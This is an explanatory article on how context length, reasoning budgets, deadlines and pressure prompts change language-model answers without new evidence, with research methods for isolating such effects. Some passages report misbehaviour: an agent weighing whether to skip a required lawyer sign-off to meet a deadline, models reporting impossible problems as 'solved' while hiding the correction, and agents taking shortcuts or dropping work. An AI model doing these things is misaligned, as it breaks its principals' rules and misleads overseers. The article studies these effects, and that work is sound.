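# How context length, time limits and compute budgets change language model answers when the evidence stays the same

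## What it means for an answer to change without new evidence

Large language models (LLMs) are programs that read text and write a continuation of it. People use them to answer questions, check documents and carry out long jobs on a computer. Whoever runs a model decides how much text goes in, how long the model may reason before it replies, and when the result is due. These conditions can change the model's answer even though they don't affect which answer is true.

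For example, someone might give a model a two-page confidentiality agreement and ask whether the company that receives secret papers may keep a copy after the agreement ends. The right answer is yes, because although clause 7 requires the company to destroy the papers, clause 9 allows its lawyers to keep one copy on file.

The person asks the same question about the same contract four times. The plain request contains only the contract and the question, and the model answers correctly with a short explanation. The padded request puts 100,000 tokens of irrelevant text (a token is a little less than a word) between the contract and the question, and the model wrongly answers, without any caveat, that clause 7 requires destruction. In the third request, the person caps the model's reasoning, and the model replies that clause 7 seems to require destruction but that it has not checked for exceptions.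 The last request ends with the sentence "you have two minutes", and the model gives the correct answer, "yes, one copy", without explaining it. These replies are invented, but experimenters have observed similar behavior in each case.

### How a model produces an answer

A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, according to a rule of thumb in *Understanding Claude Code's Context Window* (2025), a developer's blog post, so 100,000 tokens are about 75,000 words, the length of a novel. The contract itself might take 1,300 tokens. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once, including instructions, documents, earlier messages, the model's reasoning and its reply. Several of Anthropic's Claude models have windows of a million tokens, according to its documentation page *Context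 windows*. The padded contract would fill only about a tenth of such a window.

Many current models write out reasoning before they answer. OpenAI tells developers in its documentation to expect from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. A model's reasoning budget is the number of these tokens it may use before it must answer. Developers can influence how many it uses with an effort setting, or they can cap the total number of tokens it generates. OpenAI warns that a model may reach this cap while still reasoning and return no visible answer.

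Answers can also change by chance. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. This process, called sampling, can give different answers to the same prompt. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, which should make the output repeatable but often doesn't. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports 80 different texts from 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0 on one open model. All the texts matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The researchers traced the difference to server load. The number of requests that a server handles together changes the order in which it adds numbers, which changes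 the rounding. When they fixed the order of addition, all 1,000 texts were identical. The difference in birthplace wording is harmless, but *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in reasoning models a small rounding difference near the start can lead to a different line of reasoning and affect accuracy.

How often a verdict changes by chance alone depends heavily on the task. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) gave three models 500 disputes on which US appeals judges had split, asking each question 20 times in identical words at temperature 0. Claude 3.5 named different winners across the runs on 10.6% of the questions, and Gemini 1.5 did so on 50.4%. A legal expert read pairs of opposed answers and found no unsound analysis; the model had weighed the arguments differently. These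 were 2024 models, and the questions were chosen to be hard. On the much clearer questions of the US law-school admission test, leading models gave the same answer in all five samples 92% to 97% of the time, according to *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026). Verdicts on code security were much less consistent. In *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), four recent Claude models judged each of 26 prompts ten times. The models gave their own most common verdict in roughly four out of five runs, but on average all ten of a model's runs agreed on only about eight of the 26 prompts.

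A single flipped answer about clause 9 would prove very little, because a model can give different answers to the same request. P(a | q, e, c) is the probability of answer a, given question q, evidence e and constraint c. An answer "changes without new evidence" when this probability changes with c while q and e stay the same. To detect such a change, an experimenter has to run the question many times under each constraint.

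Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, asked models whether a real contract supports, contradicts or doesn't mention a given statement. They varied the format of the request, not its length or deadline. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same label all twelve times on 29 of 30 questions when the request was identical, but on only 23 when the twelve requests were spread over four formats (for example, with other questions visible alongside). The sample is small, but chance would not easily produce a drop that large. Average accuracy rose slightly, from 82.5% to 85.3%. Accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change. Qwen-3.5-4B, a small open model, scored 68 out of 90 both with and without the other questions visible, even though nine of its answers changed: four from wrong to right, four from right to wrong, and one from one wrong label to another.

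The other thing to introduce is the agent, a model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading the results until a task ends. Anthropic's *Task budgets*, another page for developers, walks through a small example in which a user asks for a security audit of some code:

1. The model thinks, then issues a command that lists the software packages the code depends on (5,000 tokens).
2. The user's program runs the command and sends back 2,800 tokens of results. The model reads them and asks for a text search, spending another 4,000.
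3. The search returns 1,200 tokens, and the model writes a report of 6,000.

That is 19,000 tokens for a short job. On long jobs the tool results pile up, and agents "often exhaust their effective context windows", according to Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*. A constraint can also affect more of what an agent does than what a model does when answering one question, because the agent decides which checks to run, when to stop, and what to tell the user about the parts it left out.

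### Three routes from a constraint to a different answer

A constraint can remove capacity if it is enforced, meaning that it stops the model whether or not anyone has told the model about it. For example, a reasoning cap might stop the model before it has compared clause 7 with clause 9. We can explain the missing comparison without asking how the model interpreted the cap. Developers can enforce several kinds of limit on agents. Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes a dollar ceiling at which the platform stops sending requests to the model and the session pauses. *Budget*, from the software tools company Docker, describes ceilings on money, tokens or working time.

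Padding also belongs under capacity, though less neatly, because the text fits in the window and nothing stops the model, but the model becomes less able to use what it has read. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) told a model that x1 is 100, that x2 equals x1 and that x3 is x2 plus 46, and asked for x3. It answered 146. When they inserted 25,000 blank spaces before the question, the model worked out that x2 is 100, then wrote that it did not have the value of x2 and could not determine x3. The study used models from 2023 and 2024, so the example shows a kind of failure but not how often current models fail.

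A constraint can also act as a signal. A perceived limit is one that the model has been told about or infers, whether or not it is real. Writing "You have two minutes" in a prompt does not start a timer, so if it changes the reply, it does so because the model has read it. Anthropic's task budgets separate perceived limits from enforced ones. The model receives a running countdown of its remaining tokens, which can affect its work from the start but which the documentation calls "a soft hint, not a hard cap". A separate setting, max_tokens, cuts the output off.

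In ordinary use, the token limit a model perceives can differ from the one enforced. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 underestimated how many tokens it had left and took shortcuts. When Cognition's engineers switched on a window of a million tokens but still capped usage at 200,000, the model went back to behaving normally. The enforced limit was 200,000 in both cases, so only the perceived limit had changed. Cognition's account is informal and gives no error rates, but it isolates the effect of the perceived limit unusually well.

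Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) tested the same contrast in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* In a hard interrupt, they ended the model's reasoning partway and required an immediate answer. In a soft interrupt, they asked it partway through to go faster but left it free to continue. On harder problems, the soft interrupt sometimes led models to stop reasoning immediately and answer wrongly, which Wu and colleagues call "panic". Lost capacity can't explain those errors, because the models could have kept reasoning. The effect of a signal also isn't proportional to the information it carries. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), negotiating models closed more deals after repeated urgency cues that didn't state the time left than after an exact countdown.

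Finally, a constraint can change which action has the highest expected value. Suppose the contract question becomes a job for an agent, which must get a lawyer's sign-off and then file a finished review by noon. Let V be the value of a review filed on time, c the expected loss from breaking the sign-off rule, and r the value of reporting honestly that the review isn't finished. If the lawyer is at her desk, following the rule yields V and skipping the sign-off yields V − c, so skipping it never yields more. If the lawyer is away until two, the agent can't both follow the rule and meet the deadline. It can report that the review isn't finished, which yields r, or skip the sign-off, which yields more whenever V − c is greater than r. The agent has the same number of tokens and the same information about the contract in both cases.

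The inequality describes the agent's situation. Experiments are needed to show whether a model's behaviour follows it, and whether that behaviour resembles human motivated reasoning (reasoning steered towards a conclusion wanted for reasons other than its truth). The inequality is still useful because it includes r, which people tend to forget when discussing deadlines. If whoever scores the work gives nothing for an honest "not finished", a shortcut is the better option as long as its expected penalty is small. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) mentions a related explanation for why models answer questions that have no answer, which is that scoring by accuracy alone rewards answering over abstaining.

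One constraint can affect an answer in all three ways at once. A real deadline that the user also announces may cut the work short, change its style from the first line, and give the model a reason to take a forbidden shortcut. Separating these effects requires experimental controls.

### Reasonable adaptation and unjustified change

Not every change is a fault. "You have two minutes" is information about the user, not about clause 9. It suggests that the person wants something usable now and won't read three paragraphs, so the bare "yes, one copy" is arguably a better reply than the full explanation. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested almost exactly this by giving six open models 2,017 questions with and without an added sentence such as "I'm in a big hurry right now". Replies shrank by about 11% on average on easy commonsense questions and by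 5.5% on graduate-level science. Accuracy barely changed on the easier sets and mostly rose on the science questions, where QwQ-32B went from 59.5% to 62.4%. The models are older and the pressure was mild, but a hurried user would hope for shorter replies that are no less accurate.

A deadline can also justify different advice, though it can't change what the contract permits. For someone who must decide in two minutes whether to shred the papers, the best advice may be "don't shred anything yet", because shredding can't be undone.

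It is also reasonable for a model to admit that its answer is incomplete. In the capped run, the model said it had not looked for exceptions, so the reader knows what remains to be done. The same issue arises on a larger scale with agents. The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Task budgets* warned that a model given a budget clearly too small for the job may decline it, cut its scope sharply or stop early with a partial result. That seems reasonable if the budget really is too small and the model reports what it left out, but when plenty of tokens remain, it needlessly leaves work undone.

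In the padded run, the model had less usable capacity and so had reason to be less certain, but it gave the wrong verdict as firmly as it had given the right one. If it had answered "probably not, but I may have missed something", a reader would have known to look again. Firmness is also a poor guide to whether the model would repeat its answer. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme distinguish confidence, which is how certain a model is of one answer, from stability, which is how far its answers agree over many runs and which a user who asks only once cannot see.

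Skipped checks are harder to catch, since the answer may still be right. An agent working under a deadline could answer "yes, one copy" without opening the contract's appendix, and be correct only because the appendix contained nothing relevant. Comparing final answers would not reveal the skipped check. *DFAH-Bench* (2026) had agents replay the same financial cases several times with no deadline, and they usually reached the same decision but often used different tool calls. To find out whether a constraint removed a check, one has to compare what the agents did as well as what they concluded, and allow for how much their methods vary without the constraint.

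A reply can look complete but contain an undisclosed gap. Yang and Wang gave 14 models 30 mechanics problems that they had made physically impossible, and required each reply to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". Three recent models failed to reject the problem in 12 of 90 replies. In 11 of those, the model noted the flaw, answered a corrected problem and still reported the original as "solved". Five of the 11 mentioned the correction only in the running text, outside the structured part of the reply that a program would read. The models had no deadline, so researchers who attribute such reports to time pressure have to show that they become more common under it.

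## How researchers separate the effect of a constraint from other causes

To find out what "you have two minutes" does to the answer about clause 9, an experimenter needs two sets of answers that differ only in the deadline. A matched-evidence comparison is an experiment that changes a constraint and keeps the question and the relevant facts the same. It takes four steps:

1. Fix the items. The experimenter picks questions with known answers, say 200 about contracts, and uses the same questions and contracts in every condition.
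2. Vary one constraint. One version of each request ends with the deadline and the other doesn't. The model, its settings and the rest of the request stay the same.
3. Sample each cell repeatedly. A cell is one question in one condition, and each cell needs several answers.
4. Compare the change with the change between two identical runs. The experimenter runs the plain request a second time and counts how many answers differ from the first plain run.

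Step 4 is easy to leave out, and omitting it can change the conclusion. Suppose 24 of the 200 answers (12%) change when the experimenter adds the deadline, and 18 (9%) change when the experimenter repeats the plain request. The deadline can then account for at most 3 of the 12 percentage points. It may account for less, because adding it also changed the wording of the request.

Those 3 points are uncertain too. With single runs on 200 questions, the margin of error on the difference is roughly six points either way, so 24 changes against 18 can't rule out that the deadline did nothing. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the noise in test scores into two parts:

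total variance = variance from the choice of questions + variance from the model's changing answers

Averaging several answers to each question reduces the variance that comes from a model answering the same question differently across attempts. Using the same questions in both conditions, which statisticians call pairing, removes much of the variance from the choice of questions, since a hard question tends to be hard in both. Wang calculates the effect for HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions. If two models each score around 50% and the analyst neither pairs nor averages, their scores must differ by 11 points to count as statistically significant. Either pairing or averaging alone lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang was comparing different models, but the same arithmetic applies to one model with and without a deadline.

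Counting changed answers can also miss a real effect. Take a yes-or-no question that the model answers correctly with probability p₀ under the plain request and p₁ under the deadline. Two plain runs disagree with probability 2p₀(1 − p₀). A plain run and a deadline run disagree with probability p₀(1 − p₁) + p₁(1 − p₀). Subtracting one from the other gives the excess that step 4 looks for:

excess = (p₀ − p₁)(2p₀ − 1)

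If the deadline lowers the model from 95% to 85%, the excess is 9 points, close to the true drop of 10. But if the model was only guessing before the deadline was imposed (p₀ = 50%), the excess is zero whatever the deadline does. Even a fall to 20% would leave the count of changed answers the same. Experimenters should therefore also compare how often each answer occurs in each condition.

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) asked a model whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography's gender from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit. But this changed the model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a harmless rewording did, because the model was usually so sure of its answer.

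*ReasonBENCH* (2025) found that scores on reasoning tasks varied between runs even at temperature 0, so researchers need to repeat runs even at that setting. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that the same prompt could get a refusal in one run and partial or full compliance in another, and that responses became less stable as temperature rose.

Researchers have to run the constrained and unconstrained requests side by side, because a model's accuracy can change between rounds of an experiment even when repeated requests within a round get identical replies. *Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) studied what small models do after accepting a user's false correction. In a late round, the researchers sent 276 requests three times each, and every set of three replies was identical. But Llama 3.2 3B, one of the models, answered 7 of 46 questions correctly in an earlier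 round and 16 of the 46 after the researchers fixed some details of the setup. An experimenter who ran requests without a deadline before those fixes and requests with one afterward could have wrongly reported that deadlines double accuracy.

### How wording and conversation can pass for pressure

A model may respond to an added deadline sentence because the prompt's wording changed, not because of the deadline. Yang, Levy and colleagues tested for this kind of effect with 919 medical exam questions. The model changed its answer on 14.9% of the questions when they swapped the patient's gender and on 14.1% when they paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone. The similar rates suggest that what looks like gender bias may mostly be a reaction to changed wording.

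They then re-examined an earlier benchmark in which other researchers had changed the gender or the writing style of 100 patient descriptions. Each combination of change, medical question and model counted as one case, for a total of 24. In 14 cases, the answers changed more than they did when the same prompt was run again. But in 12 of those 14, the effect could not be distinguished from that of a paraphrase that altered about as much text. Subtracting the variation between repeat runs, as in the contract example, would therefore have left most of the false findings in place.

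The size of the rewording matters too. One model changed 6% of its answers about whether patients could look after themselves at home when paraphrases altered 5% of the tokens, and 14% when they altered 60%. So the right control for "you have two minutes" is a neutral sentence of about the same length in the same place, perhaps "this file has two pages". Padding that adds 100,000 tokens to a two-page contract is harder to match, because no paraphrase of the contract would add that much text.

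To check whether a control this strict hides real effects, Yang, Levy and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male. The smaller model changed its answer 87% of the time, 84 percentage points more than after a paraphrase. The method can therefore detect a large effect, but with only 100 descriptions it could easily miss a small one.

The negotiation study *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* used a version of the same control when it compared an exact countdown with urgency cues. Both reminders came at the start of every message to the model, so the presence of a reminder can't explain why the results differed.

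Conversation is a separate problem because asking a question twice is enough to change some answers. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, had six small open models answer multiple-choice questions, inserted some text, and asked again. They always took the most probable answer, so random sampling can't explain the changes. A bare request to double-check turned 10.3% of the correct answers wrong. Six neutral lines, such as "Please review the question carefully", turned 19.7% wrong without suggesting any answer.

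Hu and Qu also tried six lines that asserted the same wrong answer. These turned 66.5% of correct answers wrong when no speaker was named, and 79.4% when the lines were attributed to a panel of experts. The experts' authority added about 13 points, but without the intermediate conditions, a reader could credit it with most of the 79.4%. Likewise, a study that sends "please hurry" as a second message needs another group that gets an equally long second message that doesn't mention hurrying.

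### The delay-discounting experiment

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, put the same pressure sentence into a fresh chat and into a chat already under way, and got very different results. They measured delay discounting, or how quickly a reward loses value as the wait for it gets longer. Psychologists often describe it with the formula V = A/(1 + kD), where A is the amount of money, D is the delay in days, V is what the delayed money is worth today, and k is the discount rate, which is higher when there is less patience.

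The Kirby Monetary Choice Questionnaire estimates the discount rate, k, from 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger sum later. Someone who takes $11 today over $30 in a week has a k of about 0.25 or more, and someone who turns down $54 today for $55 in 117 days has a k below about 0.00016. The questionnaire can't measure values of k outside that range.

Ozer and Nti had seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash, answer the questionnaire 30 times in each of five conditions. The first was a plain baseline, and the second described repeated failure, criticism and frustration without using the word "pressure". The third told the model, in a fresh chat, to think that it was under pressure. The last two took place in a single conversation, where the model answered the plain questionnaire and then answered again after a follow-up with the pressure sentence.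 Ozer and Nti shuffled the questions and varied whether option A or option B was the immediate reward. They also changed the dollar amounts in half of the runs in case a model had memorized the usual answers.

| Comparison | Change in k | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure-and-criticism scenario against baseline, fresh chats | 1.40-fold | 1.12 to 1.75 |
| The same, without answer sets that used one letter throughout | 1.11-fold | 0.93 to 1.32 |
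| Pressure sentence against baseline, fresh chats | 2.80-fold | 2.21 to 3.56 |
| Pressure follow-up against the first answers in the same chat | 12.62-fold | 9.73 to 16.56 |
| Pressure sentence as a follow-up against the same sentence in a fresh chat | 4.48-fold | 3.51 to 5.72 |

A researcher who tested only in conversations would have reported the 12.6-fold rise. That figure is the product of a 2.8-fold rise that also appears in a fresh chat and a further 4.5-fold rise that appears only when the sentence follows an earlier set of answers. The first answers in these conversations did not differ from the ordinary baseline, so the extra rise came with the follow-up. Ozer and Nti conclude that a model treats a repeated question as a request to answer differently, and they warn that other multi-turn studies may have measured this effect by accident.

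That seems likely, but no group got the questionnaire a second time without the pressure sentence, as Hu and Qu's models did when asked to double-check. The pressure sentence also included a request for the model's "honest responses", which in a follow-up suggests that the first ones weren't honest. So the experiment shows that most of the effect depends on the conversation, but not which part of the follow-up caused it.

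The 2.8-fold rise in fresh chats is better evidence, though it came from four of the seven models, and GPT-5.6, Kimi and Claude Sonnet didn't change. What the four were responding to is also unclear. "Think that you are under pressure" is close to an instruction to act pressured, and the scenario that described a stressful situation without naming pressure barely changed k. An informal pilot had the same problem more obviously. All 13 models that answered preferred three candies in two days to one candy now, and all 13 switched when they were told that they were under pressure and didn't want to wait. Ozer and Nti drew no conclusion from the switch, because the prompt had supplied the preference.

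The failure-and-criticism scenario no longer looked like a modest success once the researchers removed the answer sets that used a single letter throughout. Those answers don't express a preference about money. A model that writes "A" 27 times gets the highest possible k if A is the immediate reward and the lowest if A is the delayed reward. Varying the position of the options doesn't cancel this out here, because the models were very patient at baseline, so a false high score raises their average much more than a false low score reduces it.

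When researchers give language models questionnaires written for people, the models often favor one end of the answer scale, whatever the question. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a personality inventory. This tendency accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% of the variation between people. Five models gave the same number for every item. Their remedy is to balance the items so that a real trait and a habit of picking one side lead to different answers.

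### Controls from studies of social pressure

Two recent studies of social pressure, in which a user insists on a wrong answer, have controls that research on deadlines could copy. Unlike a deadline, a user's insistence is a kind of testimony about what the answer is, so the percentages in these studies don't measure how strongly deadlines affect a model's answers.

Dutta and colleagues tested how much their results depended on the exact wording of the contradiction. Before seeing any replies, two of the researchers each wrote six ways to contradict a correct answer, and the team compared all 12 with its standard wording. Models adopted the false answer less often with the new versions, by an average of 13.2 points for Qwen 3.5 4B, 22.3 for Llama 3.2 3B and 29.0 for a distilled DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters. The standard wording had been unusually effective, but the new versions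 also differed widely from one another. For Qwen, they ranged from 22.2 points below the standard wording to 8.3 points above it.

These are small models, and only 23 to 37 questions per model qualified, because the models first had to know the answer. Still, the 30-point spread between reasonable wordings is far larger than the 3 points in the contract example. Testing one deadline sentence on a thousand questions precisely measures the effect of that sentence alone. Dutta and colleagues instead treated the templates as the sample, which gives 12 data points however many questions each template covers.

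In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (October 2026), Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues tested whether the style of pressure has any effect beyond that of persistence alone. They put 200 questions to eight current models with reasoning switched off, and a scripted user then pushed a particular answer three times. The push was worded identically in all 13 conditions. In one, the user only repeated it, and in the others the user preceded it with a fallacious argument or an emotional appeal.

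Plain repetition persuaded the models in 15.0% of conversations, compared with 12.9% for fallacies and 13.2% for emotional appeals. On the same models and questions, fallacies did 3.6 percentage points worse than repetition, and emotional appeals did 3.2 points worse. Without the repetition condition, the 13.2% for emotional appeals could have been mistaken for evidence that emotion sways models. Researchers also need to compare a desperate plea about a deadline with a calm statement of the same deadline.

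Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues also separated questions that a model could reliably solve from those it couldn't, based on its first answers in the other 12 conditions. On hard logic puzzles, models gave in 3.5% of the time when they could reliably solve the puzzle and 35.5% of the time when they couldn't. In most cases where models gave in, they were not abandoning an answer they knew. An experimenter who wants to show that a deadline makes a model abandon good answers should likewise look at questions it reliably gets right without a deadline.

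### What to score separately

A single score hides most of what a reader would want to know about the four contract replies. Researchers need at least six:

- Accuracy is the share of correct answers. The grader has to accept the same answer in a different form, because a constraint may change the form. Dutta and colleagues found that their strict grader had rejected three right answers because the model had put them in full sentences.
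- The direction of errors shows whether a constraint pushes answers one way or just scatters them. Hu and Qu's six neutral lines turned 19.7% of right answers wrong, but they also turned 9.6% of wrong answers right.
- Stated confidence is what the reader sees, and it may not fall when accuracy does. Hu and Qu measured confidence from the models' internal probabilities and found that answers which had flipped to wrong were usually confident.
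- Length needs its own score because a short reply may have dropped only the explanation, or it may have dropped the exception in clause 9.
- Abstention is different from error. In one of Dutta and colleagues' tests, 58 of 126 replies failed to give the correct answer, but only 20 of them repeated the false one, while 36 abstained or hedged. Replies that a token cap cuts off belong in another category again.
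- Disclosure is whether the answer tells the reader what the model skipped. Researchers have to read for it. In Ozer and Nti's separate coding tasks, a keyword search found 95 reports that admitted a problem, while two AI judges found 259.

### Checks for a claimed pressure effect

- Did the researchers repeat the plain request, and how often did its answers change?
- Did the control request contain a harmless addition of similar length in the same place?
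- Did the pressure come in a fresh chat? If it came as a follow-up, did another group get a neutral follow-up?
- How many wordings of the pressure did they try, and did most of them work?
- Did they swap the answer options around and look for models that always picked the same letter?
- Did both conditions run at the same time, with the same settings and the same grader?
- Could the model reliably answer the questions without the constraint?
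- Is the effect larger than the margin of error? With one answer each to about 200 questions, a difference of 3 points is usually too small to tell from chance.

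## Why longer inputs lower accuracy even when the relevant facts are found

When the person put 100,000 tokens of irrelevant text between the contract and the question, the model wrongly answered that clause 7 requires destruction. It may have missed clause 9, or confused it with similar text in the padding, such as a clause from another contract. Models also use some parts of a long input better than others, so the position of the contract could have mattered. Or the model may have found clause 9, had nothing to confuse it with, and still reasoned worse because the input was long.

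The cause matters because the remedies differ. Better search helps if the model misses the clause, and removing similar documents helps if it gets confused. If length itself does the damage, every extra token has a cost. (Long inputs can also change what models refuse and which opinions they state, and some agents stop early near a supposed limit, but none of that requires a mistake about the facts.)

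### How a model looks back over its input

A model produces each new token by drawing on the earlier ones through a process called attention:

1. The model computes a list of numbers for the current token, called the query, and another list for each earlier token, called its key.
2. It multiplies the query with each key to get a score. A higher score means a closer match.
3. It converts the scores into shares that add up to 1.
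4. It averages the information stored for the earlier tokens, using the shares as weights.

This happens many times for every token, because a model has dozens of layers and each layer has several "heads" with their own queries and keys. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, writes the share that goes to the evidence as

a* = exp(s*) / (exp(s*) + Σ exp(sⱼ))

where s* is the score of the evidence and the sum covers every other token. Since the shares must add up to 1, each extra token takes a little attention away from the evidence.

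How much attention a token takes depends on its score. Suppose clause 9 is a single token that scores 12 points higher than an irrelevant one. In the 1,300-token contract, it gets 99% of the attention. Adding 100,000 irrelevant tokens lowers its share to 62%. But one other token that scores as high as clause 9 would lower its share to 50%, even without the padding.

These scores do not depend on word order, so a model also needs to encode position. Many open models, including the Llama and Qwen families, do this by rotating each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's place in the input. The score then depends on the distance between two tokens as well as on their content. A model learns to use these rotations from its training texts. If few of those texts put a question 30,000 tokens after the facts needed to answer it, the model gets little training at that distance.

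Even when padding contains no confusing text, it could lower accuracy by diluting the attention that the evidence receives or by pushing the evidence to an unfamiliar distance from the question.

### The perfect-retrieval experiment

Du and colleagues started with problems that models usually solve when the prompt is short. They split each problem into evidence and a question, and put padding between the two. They placed the evidence first because *Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 paper by Nelson Liu and colleagues, had found that models use facts near the start or end of an input better than facts in the middle. There were four tasks:

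- In the sums task, the evidence gives the values of 50 variables and the question asks for the sum of three of them.
- GSM8K consists of school maths problems. The evidence here included worked steps.
- MMLU consists of exam questions with four options.
- HumanEval is the coding test, and the evidence describes the function that the model has to write.

In separate runs, the researchers asked two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to recite the evidence and the question word for word, and counted any difference from the original as a failure. They used essays by the investor Paul Graham as padding.

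Llama recited 97.0% of the MMLU problems exactly, both without padding and with 30,000 tokens of essays as padding, but its accuracy on the same problems fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. Mistral's accuracy on the sums fell further, from 68% to 2%, even though it still recited the evidence correctly 99% of the time with 30,000 tokens of essays.

According to the paper's abstract, performance fell by "13.9%–85%", where the figures are percentage points. The larger is Llama's fall on the sums, from 96% to 11% with 30,000 tokens (a relative drop of 89%). The smaller is Mistral's fall on MMLU, from 54.1% to 40.2% with 7,500 tokens (a relative drop of 26%). Some drops were below this range, such as Llama's 5.4 points on GSM8K with 7,500 tokens.

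Retrieval wasn't always perfect. With 30,000 tokens of essays, Llama's exact recitation on the sums fell by 17 points, and Mistral's on MMLU by 28.9. Even a recitation score of 99% shows only that a model can find the evidence when asked. The model might still have failed to look it up in the run where it answered wrongly, since it wasn't asked to recite anything there.

### What the blank spaces and the masks rule out

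Du and colleagues then tried to isolate the effect of the padding's length. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with 30,000 added tokens.

| Model and task | Accuracy without padding | Essays between evidence and question | Spaces between evidence and question | Spaces before the evidence | Masked tokens between evidence and question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sums | 96.0% | −85.0 | −48.0 | −20.0 | −50.0 |
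| Llama, GSM8K | 87.8% | −12.3 | −7.0 | −7.1 | −19.6 |
| Llama, MMLU | 63.2% | −24.2 | −20.2 | −19.4 | −21.1 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 57.3% | −47.6 | −31.7 | −18.3 | −50.0 |
| Mistral, sums | 68.0% | −66.0 | −28.0 | −17.0 | −34.0 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 70.6% | −34.2 | −30.0 | −7.9 | −15.1 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 54.1% | −20.3 | −14.0 | −10.1 | −11.8 |
| Mistral, HumanEval | 34.8% | −34.8 | −11.0 | −9.8 | −7.9 |

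Blank spaces have no meaning, so the losses in that column can't come from misleading content. Essays lowered accuracy further, especially on the sums, where Llama lost 85 points with essays and 48 with spaces. On MMLU the difference was only 4 points.

Putting the spaces before the evidence leaves the evidence right next to the question, so distance can't explain the losses that remain, such as Llama's 19.4-point drop on MMLU. Distance probably explains part of the loss on the sums, which shrank from 48 points to 20 when the evidence was next to the question.

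Masking is a stricter test than padding with blank spaces because it stops the model from attending to the padding at all, while keeping token positions as if the padding were there. Accuracy still fell on every task, and dilution can't be the cause because the padding took no share of the attention.

Du and colleagues conclude that input length by itself lowers accuracy. Their results fit this conclusion, but no single condition removes both dilution and distance. Spaces before the evidence can still take attention from it, and the masked tokens always stood between the evidence and the question. The losses could therefore come from dilution in one condition and distance in the other. Small differences between the columns also mean little, because the researchers ran each experiment once. Mistral's unpadded score on GSM8K ranged from 64.2% to 70.6% across the experiments, even though the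 problems were the same.

The larger commercial models, which the researchers tested only with spaces between evidence and question, lost much less on most tests. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost nothing on the sums, 1.0 point on MMLU, 3.1 on HumanEval and 7.0 on GSM8K. Gemini 2.0 lost nothing on the sums, 1.8 points on HumanEval and 3.9 on MMLU, but gained 6.2 on GSM8K. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 6.0 points on GSM8K and 67.6 on MMLU, which left it at 14.6%. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so Claude probably often failed to name an option. Its listed scores for the sums match those for HumanEval at every length, which looks like a copying error.

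### The case against length as the cause

A year later, Liu argued that masking doesn't isolate length. In Liu's test, one sentence gives a code ("The secret code of the river is 4821"), and the prompt ends by asking for it. Liu padded the prompt with neutral text, which was either random numbers, random words, or one repeated sentence. With 32,000 tokens of unmasked padding, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B still got 96% to 99% of the codes right. When Liu masked the same padding, accuracy fell to between 48% and 54%.

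Masking the padding caused harm that leaving it visible did not. Liu attributes this to the gap of thousands of empty positions that masking creates, which never occurs in training. If Liu is right, the gap may account for part of the effect that Du and colleagues measured in the masked condition.

The blank spaces have a similar problem, since thousands of them in a row may be more a strange input than an empty one. Liu gave the same small model MMLU questions with and without about 4,000 tokens of padding. It scored 59.1% with no padding, 57.5% with neutral text, 53.9% with the text masked, and 36.0% with blank spaces. Du and colleagues had chosen spaces as the least distracting filler, but here they lowered the score by 23.1 points, compared with 1.6 for neutral text.

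*Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) also found little effect from ordinary padding. The researchers gave models batches of items to process and added irrelevant text to every item. This more than doubled the input length, but success rates for a given number of items stayed broadly similar.

Models still seem able to look up a single fact after a lot of neutral padding, but it is less clear whether they can reason equally well after the same padding. Liu repeated the masked MMLU test on two other models and found the same kind of loss that Du and colleagues had reported, 11 to 18 points with 30,000 tokens. Liu didn't test visible neutral text on MMLU beyond about 4,000 tokens, so these results don't show how much of that loss would remain without the gap. The code test used only models with up to 3 billion parameters, and looking up a code takes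 no reasoning.

### Similar text does more damage

Liu also replaced the neutral padding with more sentences of the same form, which gave codes for the forest, the river and other nouns. At 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%.

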